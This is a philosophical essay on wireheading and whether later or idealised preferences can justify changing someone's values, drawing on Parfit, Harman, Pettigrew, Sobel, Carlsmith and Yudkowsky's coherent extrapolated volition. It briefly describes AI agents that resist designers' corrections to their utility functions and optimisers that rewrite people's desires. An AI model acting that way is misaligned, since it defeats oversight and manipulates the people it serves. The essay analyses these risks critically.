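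The theorem also doesn't show that anyone *ought* to judge a change by their present values. The realistic agent keeps its goals because its designers built it to judge the future by them. The hedonistic agent makes no mistake by its own standard when it types the command, and neither does a person who accepts the wire because they care only about being satisfied at each moment. Persuading such a person to refuse would require an argument about which standard to use.

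### Refusing to improve

People in the past who judged changes by the values they held at the time would also have refused many that we now consider progress. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They call static moral values "clearly undesirable", although they think most random changes would be worse.

Everitt and colleagues describe two versions of this problem for realistic agents. If the designers give the agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the function. If the agent is supposed to learn its values by revising its utility function, it will want to stop learning, because a revised function would lead to worse choices as judged by the current one.

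A slaveholder might refuse to spend a year living among the people he has enslaved because he suspects that he would come back an abolitionist, which would be bad by his present values. His reasoning has the same form as Gandhi's, and the rule gives him no way to tell that his case is different.

If the slaveholder expects the year to convince him by showing him facts and arguments, he already has some reason to doubt his view, just as someone who expects an audit to find errors has reason to doubt the accounts. Gandhi has no such reason, because he doesn't expect the pill to teach him anything about murder. Someone whose present values include wanting to be right about what matters can therefore welcome the year and still refuse the pill.

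This reply works less well when nobody can predict a change's results. Suppose the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but might alter his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. He might discover that he had been wrong about something important, or he might lose his concern for other people. He can use his present values to judge how bad the second result would be, but not how likely it is, and afterwards he might be unable to tell which had happened.

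### Being glad afterwards

People often consult their later preferences when making decisions. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman called this "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning in a 2009 paper. In her example, she is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She reasons that she should work, because she will be glad tomorrow if she does and will regret going to the film.

Harman thinks the same reasoning can fail even when the later gladness is reasonable. Suppose a teenage girl is wondering whether to have a baby now, although she could give a child a much better start if she waited ten years. If she has the baby, she will love him and be glad she had him, but it doesn't follow that she should have him now. Her gladness will come from her attachment to a particular child, which she can't have before he exists. Harman makes a similar argument about parents deciding whether a deaf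 baby should have cochlear implants. They can predict that they will love the person the child becomes and be glad of his life as it is, but this doesn't settle what they should decide.

The young mother's case goes further than Sotala's anti-wirehead, whose later preference for agony is easy to dismiss as deranged. The mother is sane and well informed, and nobody has tampered with her. So a defender of the wire can't rescue the appeal to later approval just by making the wirehead more reasonable.

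It helps to ask what the person would think later if they had chosen the other way. Harman would be glad to have worked, and if she saw the film instead, she would wish she had worked. But the girl will be glad of her child whether she has one now or waits until she is 25. The wire is like the girl's case, because a person who accepts it will be glad they did, and a person who refuses it will probably be glad they refused.

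### Parfit's nobleman, addict and poet

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a conflict between a man's earlier and later selves. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in a few years, and he means to give the land to the peasants. Because he is afraid that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard him as having ceased to exist.

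In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might feel that only the young man she married could release her from the promise, and that she would betray him by doing what her husband now asks. If we side with the young man, it may be partly because we like his ideals. If he had been a young reactionary who made his wife promise to keep the land from the peasants, many of us would hope she broke the promise.

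Suppose we judge how well a life goes by adding up the desires satisfied in it. Parfit's addict craves his drug every morning and always gets it. If each morning's desire has a strength of 5 and he lives for another 10,000 days, they add up to 50,000, and his wish not to be addicted would have to be enormously strong to outweigh them. Parfit therefore considers counting only "global" preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, so by this measure becoming addicted is bad for them.

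Counting global preferences gives the right answer about the addict because the drug does not change them. The wirehead machine could replace those preferences too. If it gave someone a very strong preference for a whole life spent on the wire, a theory that added up global preferences could favour using the machine.

Parfit describes a man who, when young, wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would still want it later. He now has no desire to write poems, and few people would say that he should write some anyway for the sake of his younger self.

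But if past desires count for nothing, then so does a rewritten objector's old wish to be left alone. Changing him against that wish may have wronged him, but this doesn't give anyone a reason to change him back. His old wish could give such a reason only if it still counted after he lost it, and then the young poet's wish might still count too.

### Choosing what one can't imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices can't be properly judged either before or after they are made. An experience can teach people something they could not have learned without having it, and it can also change what they care about. In one of her examples, you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say life is wonderful, but you can't imagine what being a vampire is like. You can't simply trust their enthusiasm, since becoming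 vampires changed their tastes. Paul thinks that having a first child is a real choice of this kind.

She suggests that people can still choose rationally by asking instead whether they want to find out what the new life is like and who they would become. This makes sense for parenthood, because parents go on discovering things for decades. Curiosity is a much weaker reason to take the wire, because the person would learn what it feels like almost at once and then have that feeling for ever. Some choices also don't depend on what the experience is like. The doctor who wants to end malaria can refuse the wire without being able to imagine its pleasure.

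In "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006), Krister Bykvist considers a more ordinary case, in which you know that you will prefer being single if you marry and being married if you stay single. Whatever you choose, you will wish you had chosen differently. Bykvist argues that how you would feel about a life if you never led it is irrelevant to what is prudent. Suppose that if you married, you would rate marriage 4 and single life 6, and if you stayed single, you would rate single life 3 and marriage 8. On Bykvist's view, the 6 and the 8 don't count, because each rates a life you wouldn't be leading. That leaves 4 for marriage and 3 for single life, so you should marry.

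This is a sensible way to deal with envy. But it gives little reason to reject wireheading if one compares only the later selves, because the wirehead is delighted with their life. To avoid that conclusion, one also has to give weight to the preferences of the person who is choosing.

### Adding up the selves

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group who must make one decision. In one of his examples, a woman called Aneri is choosing whether to train as a police officer or a conservation officer, and she knows that each job would change her values. If *u*ᵢ(*a*) is how highly self *i* rates option *a*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight that self receives, then the value of the option is

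*V*(*a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*a*).

The sum covers the selves who would exist if the person chose *a*. When the results are uncertain, one takes the expected value.

Here is an invented example for the wire. A dash means that the self would not exist if the person chose that option.

| Self | Rating of the wire | Rating of refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present self | 0 | 10 |
| Later self with the wire | 10 | – |
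| Later self without it | – | 7 |

Give the present self a weight of *w* and whichever later self exists a weight of 1 − *w*. Then

*V*(wire) = 0 × *w* + 10 × (1 − *w*) = 10 − 10*w*, and

*V*(refusal) = 10 × *w* + 7 × (1 − *w*) = 7 + 3*w*.

The wire scores higher than refusal if 10 − 10*w* > 7 + 3*w*, that is, if *w* is below 3/13, or about 0.23. So the present self can block the wire with less than half the weight. At a weight of 0.3, for example, refusal scores 7.9 and the wire scores 7.

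### What fixes the weights

Pettigrew's formula doesn't specify the weights, and he thinks rational people can set them differently. One simple rule counts each year of life equally. If the present self counts as one year and the later self as *N* years, the present self's weight is *w* = 1 / (*N* + 1), and the formula favors the wire if it lasts at least four years. Denisbider's machine offers eternal bliss, which would reduce the present self's weight to almost nothing. A rule that seems fair to every moment of a life therefore favors the machine, because the machine can add more moments.

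A person's past preferences could count too. If someone has wanted nothing to do with the wire for 40 years, those years would add to the case against it. But the young poet's preferences would then help determine how he spends his evenings as an older man, which few people would accept.

Another approach uses Parfit's idea of psychological connectedness, the memories, intentions and character traits that link a person at one time to the same person at another. A later self who has little in common with the present one would get less weight. This seems promising for the wire, but it is hard to put into the sum. Suppose the present self has a weight of 0.2, the ordinary later self 0.8 and the wired self only 0.4. Refusal scores 7.6 and the wire scores 4. Subtracting 10 from every rating shouldn't change which option wins if the ratings have no natural zero. But refusal then scores −2.4 and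 the wire −2, so the wire wins, because the smaller weight shrinks bad ratings as well as good ones.

Making the weights for each option add up to 1 fixes this problem. If the person takes the wire, the present self then has a third of the weight and the wired self has two-thirds. The wire scores about 6.7 against 7.6 for refusal, and subtracting 10 from everything no longer reverses the order. But the weight that the wired self loses goes to the present self, so the more drastically a change would alter someone, the more their present values decide whether to make it. One may accept this for the wire, but it would give the same advantage to the present values of the slaveholder who is thinking of spending a year among the people he has enslaved.

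### Whether the scales are comparable

The sum also assumes that a 10 from the wired self means the same as a 10 from the present self. Pettigrew recognises that his method needs such comparisons and defends them at length. To see how much depends on this, let one point on the wired self's scale be worth λ points on the scale that the other two selves share. The wire then wins if

*w* < (10λ − 7) / (10λ + 3).

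| λ | The wire wins if the present self's weight is |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Never |
| 1 | Below 0.23 |
| 2 | Below 0.57 |
| 10 | Below 0.90 |

If the wired self's desire is ten times as strong as the scale suggested, the present self needs at least nine-tenths of the weight to refuse. A machine that could strengthen the desire could overcome any weight below 1.

One might try to match the two selves' scales by finding something both dislike equally, such as toothache, and asking how much of it each would endure to get what they want. This could work for Mr. B., who presumably disliked toothache equally whether or not his stimulator was on. It would help much less with a wirehead, because the machine may have changed their attitude to toothache too. The method therefore becomes less reliable as changes become more thorough, even though thorough changes are where the comparison matters most.

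If the two scales can't be compared at all, nobody can say that the wire is better or worse for the person. The philosopher Richard Arneson points out that if a friend accidentally swallowed a pill that transformed his desires, we should then be, on balance, neither glad nor sad for his sake.

### Replacing one desire with another

The pill in Michael St. Jules's 2024 forum post about the replaceability of desires comes from Arneson. In Arneson's version, the pill would make a happily married philosopher who loves mountain biking want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. It would also raise his lifetime well-being, and if that settles what is best for him, then everything he now loves is replaceable. John Rawls complained that such a theory turns us into "bare persons", who would give up any loyalty for a more satisfying one.

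St. Jules compares this to the objection that utilitarianism implies we should kill people and replace them with happier ones. In both cases, new satisfactions are supposed to make up for the loss of old ones. His solution adapts the view that we should make existing people happy but have no reason to create happy people. Similarly, he holds that we should satisfy the preferences people have, but gain nothing by creating a preference in order to satisfy it.

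This removes the optimiser's incentive to make Ann want the banana she already has rather than fetch her an apple, because the new desire has no value in itself and her wish for the apple is still unsatisfied.

St. Jules doesn't think a ban on forcing pills on people would be enough. If the pill really were better for Arneson, the ban would stop us from doing him good, so it would be unclear what the ban was protecting. A rule against giving someone the pill ourselves also wouldn't explain why we should stop others from doing so.

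One still has to decide which preferences already count. The simplest answer is to count only those that exist now, but that leaves out a child harmed by its mother's heavy drinking during pregnancy, who has no preferences yet. When this objection came up in the discussion of Jeff Kaufman's post on wireheading, a commenter replied that the child will exist anyway, whereas the contented wirehead will exist only if somebody forces the wire on a person who doesn't want it. So one could count every preference that will exist whatever we decide. The child's preferences would then matter, but a prospective wirehead's desire for the wire would be no reason to create that desire.

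St. Jules appeals to what he calls the Platinum Rule, which is to treat others as they would have us treat them. A reader asked which of their wishes this refers to, because people want different things at different times. If we go by what they want now, we have to ignore changes we know are coming anyway. If we go by what they would want over a lifetime in which we did nothing, then, oddly, we shouldn't warn a man who is about to swallow the pill because he thinks it is a sweet, since he will end up glad he took it. St. Jules replied that he wasn't entirely committed to the rule, but still thought that adding a preference was different from neglecting one.

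Some replacements also seem clearly good. The philosopher Richard Chappell mentioned helping children develop new interests, and not marrying the first person one falls in love with. St. Jules answered that a child who comes to enjoy the violin was usually disposed to enjoy it already, and that we can count this disposition even before anyone knows about it. But most people's brains may also be disposed to enjoy the wire. If hidden dispositions count, plain wireheading could satisfy a disposition the person already has, and St. Jules would need to explain why their stated objection to it counts for more. His view gives a stronger argument against the machine's second step, in which it rewrites the objection.

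The view does allow people to change themselves. Another reader described a bisexual woman who loves her female partner but would have preferred to be with a man, and who might want a pill that removed that preference. St. Jules agreed that taking it can make sense if it serves something she already wants, such as being more satisfied with her life.

### Whether the rewritten person is someone else

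The commenter on Kaufman's post thought that changing someone's preferences as radically as the wire requires was almost the same as killing them and replacing them with a new person. This would explain why the wirehead's gladness seems irrelevant. The new person's pleasure doesn't make up for the loss of the old one, just as a murderer couldn't make up for a death by having a child.

The claim that a change of preference replaces one person with another is hard to believe if it is all-or-nothing. People fall in love, lose their faith or stop caring about their careers, and we still regard them as the same people. St. Jules points out that somebody could lose their most important preference and keep their memories, intelligence and personality. Chappell's version is more plausible because it allows for degrees. He suggests that the more someone manipulates your values, the less the later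 person is you, and that a change benefits you only if the gain in welfare outweighs this loss of identity. On this version, Mr. B. lost very little of his identity when his taste in music changed, but only an enormous gain in welfare could make up for a father's loss of love for his daughter.

Chappell also thinks that outside manipulation usually breaks psychological continuity more than natural development does. But if the machine changed a person by a tiny amount each day for 30 years, each day's self would be very much like the previous day's, and the result could still be the same contented wirehead. An objection based on identity must therefore compare the person at the beginning with the person at the end. By that comparison, many people who have simply grown old have also largely become someone else.

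Parfit's nobleman example shows another problem with the objection. The young nobleman told his wife that if he lost his ideals, she should no longer regard him as her husband, and she might take this as a reason to keep her promise. But if the middle-aged man really is somebody else, the young man signed away another person's future estate without asking him.

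## Idealised preferences as the standard

The young nobleman wants the peasants to have his land, but the middle-aged man he becomes wants to keep it. His wife could side with one of them or give each some weight. She could also try to work out what her husband would want if he knew all the relevant facts and reasoned clearly. Many philosophers think this kind of idealised preference is a better guide to what is good for a person than what they happen to want at a given time.

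Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommend theories of this kind as a promising basis for the goals of a very powerful AI. Like Zinke, they expect that a machine designed only to maximise desire satisfaction would rewrite people's desires, partly because those desires are often inconsistent or conflict with other people's. Idealised preferences seem to offer some protection, because rewiring someone who objects doesn't change what he would have wanted beforehand if he had been better informed.

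### What the different versions idealise

The proposal is attractive because people's preferences can rest on ordinary mistakes. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. He also imagines having no desire for pineapple, although he would love it if he tasted it. Sobel traces the idea back to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the better of two things for a person is the one they would prefer for its own sake, moral considerations aside, if they were fully acquainted with both. Later philosophers disagree about what to idealise besides the person's knowledge.

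In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. He calls this procedure cognitive psychotherapy, and it excludes praise, punishment and pressure. A woman who refuses the wire only because she wrongly thinks it would hurt would lose her objection. Another who refuses because she wants to raise her children might picture the bliss every day for a year and still refuse. But if the wire gave a wirehead a desire that no fact could weaken, Brandt's test would count that desire as rational too.

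Peter Railton (1986) uses a fully informed version of a person as that person's adviser. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk because it is familiar. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) attributes to Railton the view that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. The adviser is useful because informed people don't need the same things as ignorant ones. A man who knew every street in Paris would have no use for a map, but he would want his lost self to have one.

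Shemmer argues that an idealised adviser can reasonably want me to want something only if I could come to want it rationally, so what the adviser wants for me depends on what it could reliably convey to me. This would count against the wirehead machine. An adviser who knew how good the wire felt might be unable to convey that to someone who objects to the machine, and rewiring that person's brain would not be a rational way for them to acquire the desire.

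David Lewis (1989) holds that to value something is to want to want it, and that what is valuable is what we would value if we imagined it as fully as possible. Someone who fully imagined the wire might strongly want it and still wish he didn't, in which case he would not value it. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), doubts that second-order desires deserve this authority if desires are all we have to go on. A smoker's craving may be stronger than her wish not to crave, and it is unclear why the weaker desire should take priority merely because it is about the stronger one.

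Smith's own standard is what people would want if they were fully rational, which requires true beliefs and a coherent, unified set of desires. He expects fully rational people to agree about what to do in any given circumstances. If he is right, a rational objector and a rational wirehead would reach the same conclusion about wireheading. But nobody has shown that people who start with such different desires would agree. Coherence alone doesn't help the objector either, because someone who wants only bliss has fewer conflicting desires than someone who wants to write, raise children and get enough sleep.

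All four accounts start from somebody's existing psychology. Once informed, the objector may still refuse, and the wirehead will probably still accept, since after years on the wire he has little left to learn about it. So we still have to choose between the earlier person and the later one. A defender can say that we should always inform the person as he was before the machine intervened. That is reasonable after a single, sudden intervention, but harder to apply to Bob, whose feed may have been shaping his views since he was a boy.

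### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applies the idea to everyone at once. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not help him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew better his "volition", and proposes that a superintelligent AI should predict the volitions of all living people and act where they agree. He describes this prediction in a series of clauses, and the table adds what each might mean for the wire.

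| Clause | Yudkowsky's explanation | Applied to the wire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knew more | Fred learns where the diamond is and asks for box B | People who think the wire hurts drop that objection |
| Thought faster | After another week's thought, someone finds a simpler way to reach a banana | People notice consequences they had missed, such as never helping anyone again |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody | Some people wish they cared less about pleasure, while others wish they felt less guilty about it |
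| Had grown up farther together | People influence one another, so the AI should not predict what each would become alone in a padded cell | A father's decision takes account of years of talking to his daughter |
| Where the extrapolation converges | If people's future decisions are unpredictable, the AI leaves their options open | If some predicted futures accept the wire and others refuse it, people decide later |
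| Where our wishes cohere | A strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, muddled wish of 60 per cent | A firm minority might block a lukewarm majority |
| Extrapolated as we wish | People have a say in which of their desires count | An objector can exclude any desire that a machine might give him |
| Interpreted as we wish | The procedure can rewrite or replace itself | People could adopt a different procedure, with different protections |

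Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust a prediction. *Spread* is how unpredictable someone's volition is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when a man would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now, ranging from something they would readily agree with to something they would find incomprehensible.

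The AI should be more willing to act on a distant self's warning than on its positive advice. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. By the same rule, a prediction that our distant selves would love wireheading would justify preserving the technology but not using it on anyone.

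The protection is weaker than it looks, though. While writing the essay, Yudkowsky came to think that these rules about influence might belong in a later arrangement that people would choose for themselves, not necessarily in the AI's first instructions. He also admits that if 80 per cent of humanity turned out to be selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent or make sure that they grew up selfish too. He won't have the programmers forbid this in advance, because they would then be imposing their own values on everyone. As a safeguard he considers a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop it.

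Idealising what people want doesn't by itself give anyone a right to keep their own preferences, so a majority that wanted the wire for everyone could vote to change the minority's preferences. A right to keep them would have to come from the majority's idealised wishes, or from a principle that doesn't depend on what people want.

### Whether one adviser can know every life

Full information about the wire would have to include how it feels. Sobel counts an accurate impression of what each option would be like as part of full information, and quotes the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's phrase "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". A person could know all the chemistry of pineapple and still not know whether they would like it. But learning what something feels like can change a person, so it is hard for one adviser to know every option equally well.

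Sobel had earlier called the whole approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). One of his examples, which he recalls in 2009, is a first kiss. To know what all your possible first kisses would be like, an adviser would have to experience each of them as somebody who had never been kissed, which is impossible after the first. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general point that the limitations the theory removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

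The same difficulty arises with the wire, even though there are only two lives to compare. Suppose a retired bus driver gets great pleasure from his allotment and the first tomatoes of the year. An adviser who has experienced the wire may now find tomatoes dull. She can remember that the driver loves them, but she can't easily recall what it is like to be delighted by a tomato and want nothing better. An adviser who has never had the wire can appreciate the tomatoes, but she has to guess what the wire's pleasure is like.

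One possible repair is to have the adviser live each life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. She would then experience the tomatoes without comparing them with the wire. But she would still have to use a single set of tastes to judge both memories at the end, and remembering the wire might change how she felt about the memory of the tomatoes.

Rosati (1995) asks whether we can evaluate our options except from inside the lives they would lead to. She also doubts that a fully informed self would have authority over us. As Norlin (1995) summarises her argument, what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who knew what every life open to the bus driver would be like might share very few of his concerns, and he could reasonably wonder why the adviser's wishes should guide him.

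Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, discusses Rosati's related argument that full-information theories identify people with their current motivations, although someone may hold ideals that conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals can be among their motivations. This reply helps an objector who feels drawn to the wire but whose ideal is to be useful, because the adviser would have to start with that ideal. It no longer helps once the machine has replaced the ideal.

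The adviser may not need complete knowledge for a decision about the wire. She could learn that its pleasure is a hundred times as intense as the bus driver's best day without feeling that pleasure. If the driver gives such pleasure any weight, the figure might change his mind without changing his love of tomatoes. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are much stronger against a theory that ranks every possible life than against an attempt to correct one mistake.

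### Why improve the desires at all?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) questions whether anyone who thinks that desires make things good has a reason to appeal to idealised desires instead of actual ones. He compares desires to a watch. We replace a watch's battery because there is a correct time, which the watch might fail to show. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a watch with a flat battery would still be right. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for them, it is unclear what a better-informed desire would get right.

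Sobel describes the resulting dilemma. A theory based on actual desires has a natural rationale, but it implies that milk is good for Lonnie. Informed desires give more plausible results, but Enoch suspects that philosophers choose them only for that reason. People often imagine an option more fully when they are unsure whether it would be good for them, but Enoch thinks they do this because they assume there is an independent fact about what is good. He concedes that his objection is weaker against philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value.

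In reply, Sobel describes a careful taste test, in which people cleanse their palates between ice creams and try the flavours in different orders. The organisers don't need to know beforehand which flavour anyone likes best, because they only want people to judge the ice cream and not the toothpaste they used that morning. Sobel thinks information similarly helps people to desire an option as it really is, rather than as they falsely imagine it. He also points out that philosophers who wanted to rig the answers would be unlikely to choose an adviser whose opinions are so hard to discover.

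Enoch might still object that an informed self's desires are foreign to the actual person. Many philosophers accept desire theories to avoid this kind of alienation. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why anyone should care about their own good if it need not have anything to do with what motivates them. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Robert Noggle describes the underlying intuition that the standards for judging someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own ends. Sobel answers that people willingly ask locals which restaurants are good, and don't find it threatening that the answers might give them new desires.

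This is a good answer to Enoch, but it explains only why we should correct mistakes. The wirehead understands the wire and wants it as it is. By Sobel's reasoning, his desire is more genuinely directed at its object than the aversion of an objector, who may be guessing what the wire is like. The anti-wirehead also knows what agony feels like. If we set their desires aside, it must be because of how those desires arose or what the person wanted earlier, and neither reason concerns misinformation.

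### When the order of learning changes the result

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. If he reads it, he will think it showed him a more compelling way to live. If he doesn't, he may see it as brainwashing. Being fully informed seems to require reading the novel, but that doesn't settle which description is right.

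Carlsmith gives a similar example that is closer to wireheading. In it, people who spend time in bliss machines come to regard doing so as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. These signals differ from those of travel or romantic love only in strength. You learn that the machine would affect you in the same way, although you currently prioritise other things. Carlsmith asks whether the experience would distort your values or show you what you had been missing, and doubts that the question has an answer.

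He also points out that two versions of a person could eventually learn all the same things and still end up with different values, because they learned them in a different order. Here is an invented case. Let *c* be the weight that Nadia gives to what she achieves, and 1 − *c* the weight she gives to how she feels. She starts with *c* = 0.5 and refuses the wire whenever *c* is above 0.5. She has two things to learn, how the wire feels and how it feels to finish a project that took ten years. Each experience moves her halfway towards caring only about what it offers:

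after the wire, *c* becomes *c* / 2, and

after the project, *c* becomes (*c* + 1) / 2.

| Order | Start | After the first experience | After the second | Her decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wire, then project | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | Refuses the wire |
| Project, then wire | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | Accepts the wire |

Nadia has the same information in both cases. Repeating the experiences, as Brandt's procedure suggests, would not help. If she alternated between them for long enough, *c* would settle at about one third after each session on the wire and two thirds after each project, so her answer would depend on when she stopped. Here the most recent experience has the most influence. If people were more attached to their first experience, the results would be reversed, but the order would still matter.

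Order doesn't matter in the same way when someone reasons correctly about facts. If one piece of evidence triples the odds that a flat is damp and an independent piece quadruples them, the odds rise twelvefold whichever comes first. No comparable rule determines how an experience ought to change what Nadia cares about. We could tell her to give both experiences equal weight, but that would be a judgement about how her values should develop, which she couldn't discover by learning more about the wire or the project.

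Carlsmith also finds problems with letting people decide for themselves how to reflect. Someone may be torn between several ways of reflecting, or may prefer a bad one, such as never reading anything that might upset their beliefs. If we ask instead which way they would choose after reflecting properly, we must already know what proper reflection is. Carlsmith adds that it isn't enough for the person to approve of the procedure afterwards, because such approval is too easy to get.

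He considers a partial test, which he credits to a discussion with Carl Shulman: it counts against a method of persuasion if the method would have worked whatever its message. Denisbider's machine fails because it could have made people love counting blades of grass. But people's attachment to the town they were born in also fails, since they would have grown attached to any other town in the same way, and that attachment seems harmless. The egoist novel passes because it works only through its particular content.

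Yudkowsky had already noticed that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. This did not worry him much, as long as people ended up somewhere nice. That may be acceptable if every end point would seem nice to people now. It is less reassuring for wireheading, because people disagree about whether permanent bliss is a nice place to end up.

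Nobody knows how often the outcome of reflection depends on its order in practice. Carlsmith allows that many different routes might lead to roughly the same values. Nadia's case shows only that full information doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Purified preferences

Economists idealise preferences on a smaller scale. Cafeteria customers may choose cake if it is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is there. Since these choices conflict, an economist who wants to satisfy the customers' preferences may try to work out what they would choose if they made no errors. In "Preference purification and the inner rational agent" (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that this treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. They find no good evidence that such an agent exists.

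Suppose a customer knows how many calories the cake has, has thought about her health, and isn't in a hurry. She may still like both options and take whichever she sees first. She has no false belief to correct, and there is no reason why one of the two choices must be her true preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct people's mistakes without supposing that everyone has an inner rational agent. He seems right about clear mistakes, such as choosing a cake without knowing that it contains nuts. But if someone's preferences are inconsistent for some other reason, correcting mistakes won't make them consistent.

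AI researchers face a similar problem when they try to infer what people want from what they do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that a common method assumes people usually, but not always, choose what they prefer. The probability of a choice *c* is taken to be proportional to

exp(β × E[*U*(*c*)]),

where E[*U*(*c*)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random. Suppose a woman's utility is 1 for an hour of brain stimulation and 0 for a walk, and her β is 2. The model then predicts that she will choose the stimulation about 88 per cent of the time.

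Other assumptions fit her choices equally well. Suppose her utility for stimulation is −1 and her β is −2, meaning that she tends to pick the worse option. Their product is still 2, so the predicted choices are identical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a preference for simpler models can't rule out such explanations. An AI therefore needs further assumptions about which choices are errors. It seems safe to assume that people don't systematically seek what they hate. But for Portenoy's patient, who begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator and then demanded it back, the main difficulty is deciding which behaviour was the error.

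Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, which may not be comparable on a common scale. On this view, a woman deciding between caring for her mother and taking a job abroad may have no hidden ranking for an AI to uncover. If she takes the job and comes to love her new life, she may have become attached to it without learning that her earlier view was wrong. An AI that accepted only preference changes due to better information would disregard this attachment, while an AI that accepted every change would also accept those caused by wireheading.

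### How far to trust an informed self

Idealised preferences are still useful despite these problems. Carlsmith expects that his possible idealised selves would disagree about many things, but that few if any would want to eat as many bricks as possible. If nearly every reasonable way of informing someone leads to the same answer, it matters much less which way is right. A doctor who wants to help people herself might refuse the wire however she learned about it, and a man who cares only about his own enjoyment might always accept, but the answer for somebody like Nadia would depend on how she was informed.

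A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that people improve themselves in small steps, approving each one before taking it. This avoids handing the decision to an adviser they can't understand. But as with gradual wireheading, they would need to judge where the series of steps was heading as well as each step.

People should probably trust their informed selves less as those selves become stranger. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines. This being says that this is somewhat like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The actual Carlsmith can see why the puppies would be good, but he cannot tell whether the being has discovered something precious or gone mad.

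Yudkowsky is much more cautious about people acting on predicted preferences than about an AI doing so. He thinks nobody should act on a prediction of what a friend would want unless the friend would readily agree with it. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should act on the prediction, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of running other people's lives. He doesn't extend this rule to an AI, which he thinks needs different precautions. But an AI that could alter the person who disagreed seems to need at least as strict a rule.

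Suppose an AI tells an objector that his informed self would accept the wire. He can ask what his informed self knows that he doesn't. If the answer is that he has misjudged how his family would cope, he can check this and perhaps change his mind. If the answer is only that anyone who felt the wire would want to keep it, he may already know that, and it may be one of his reasons for refusing.
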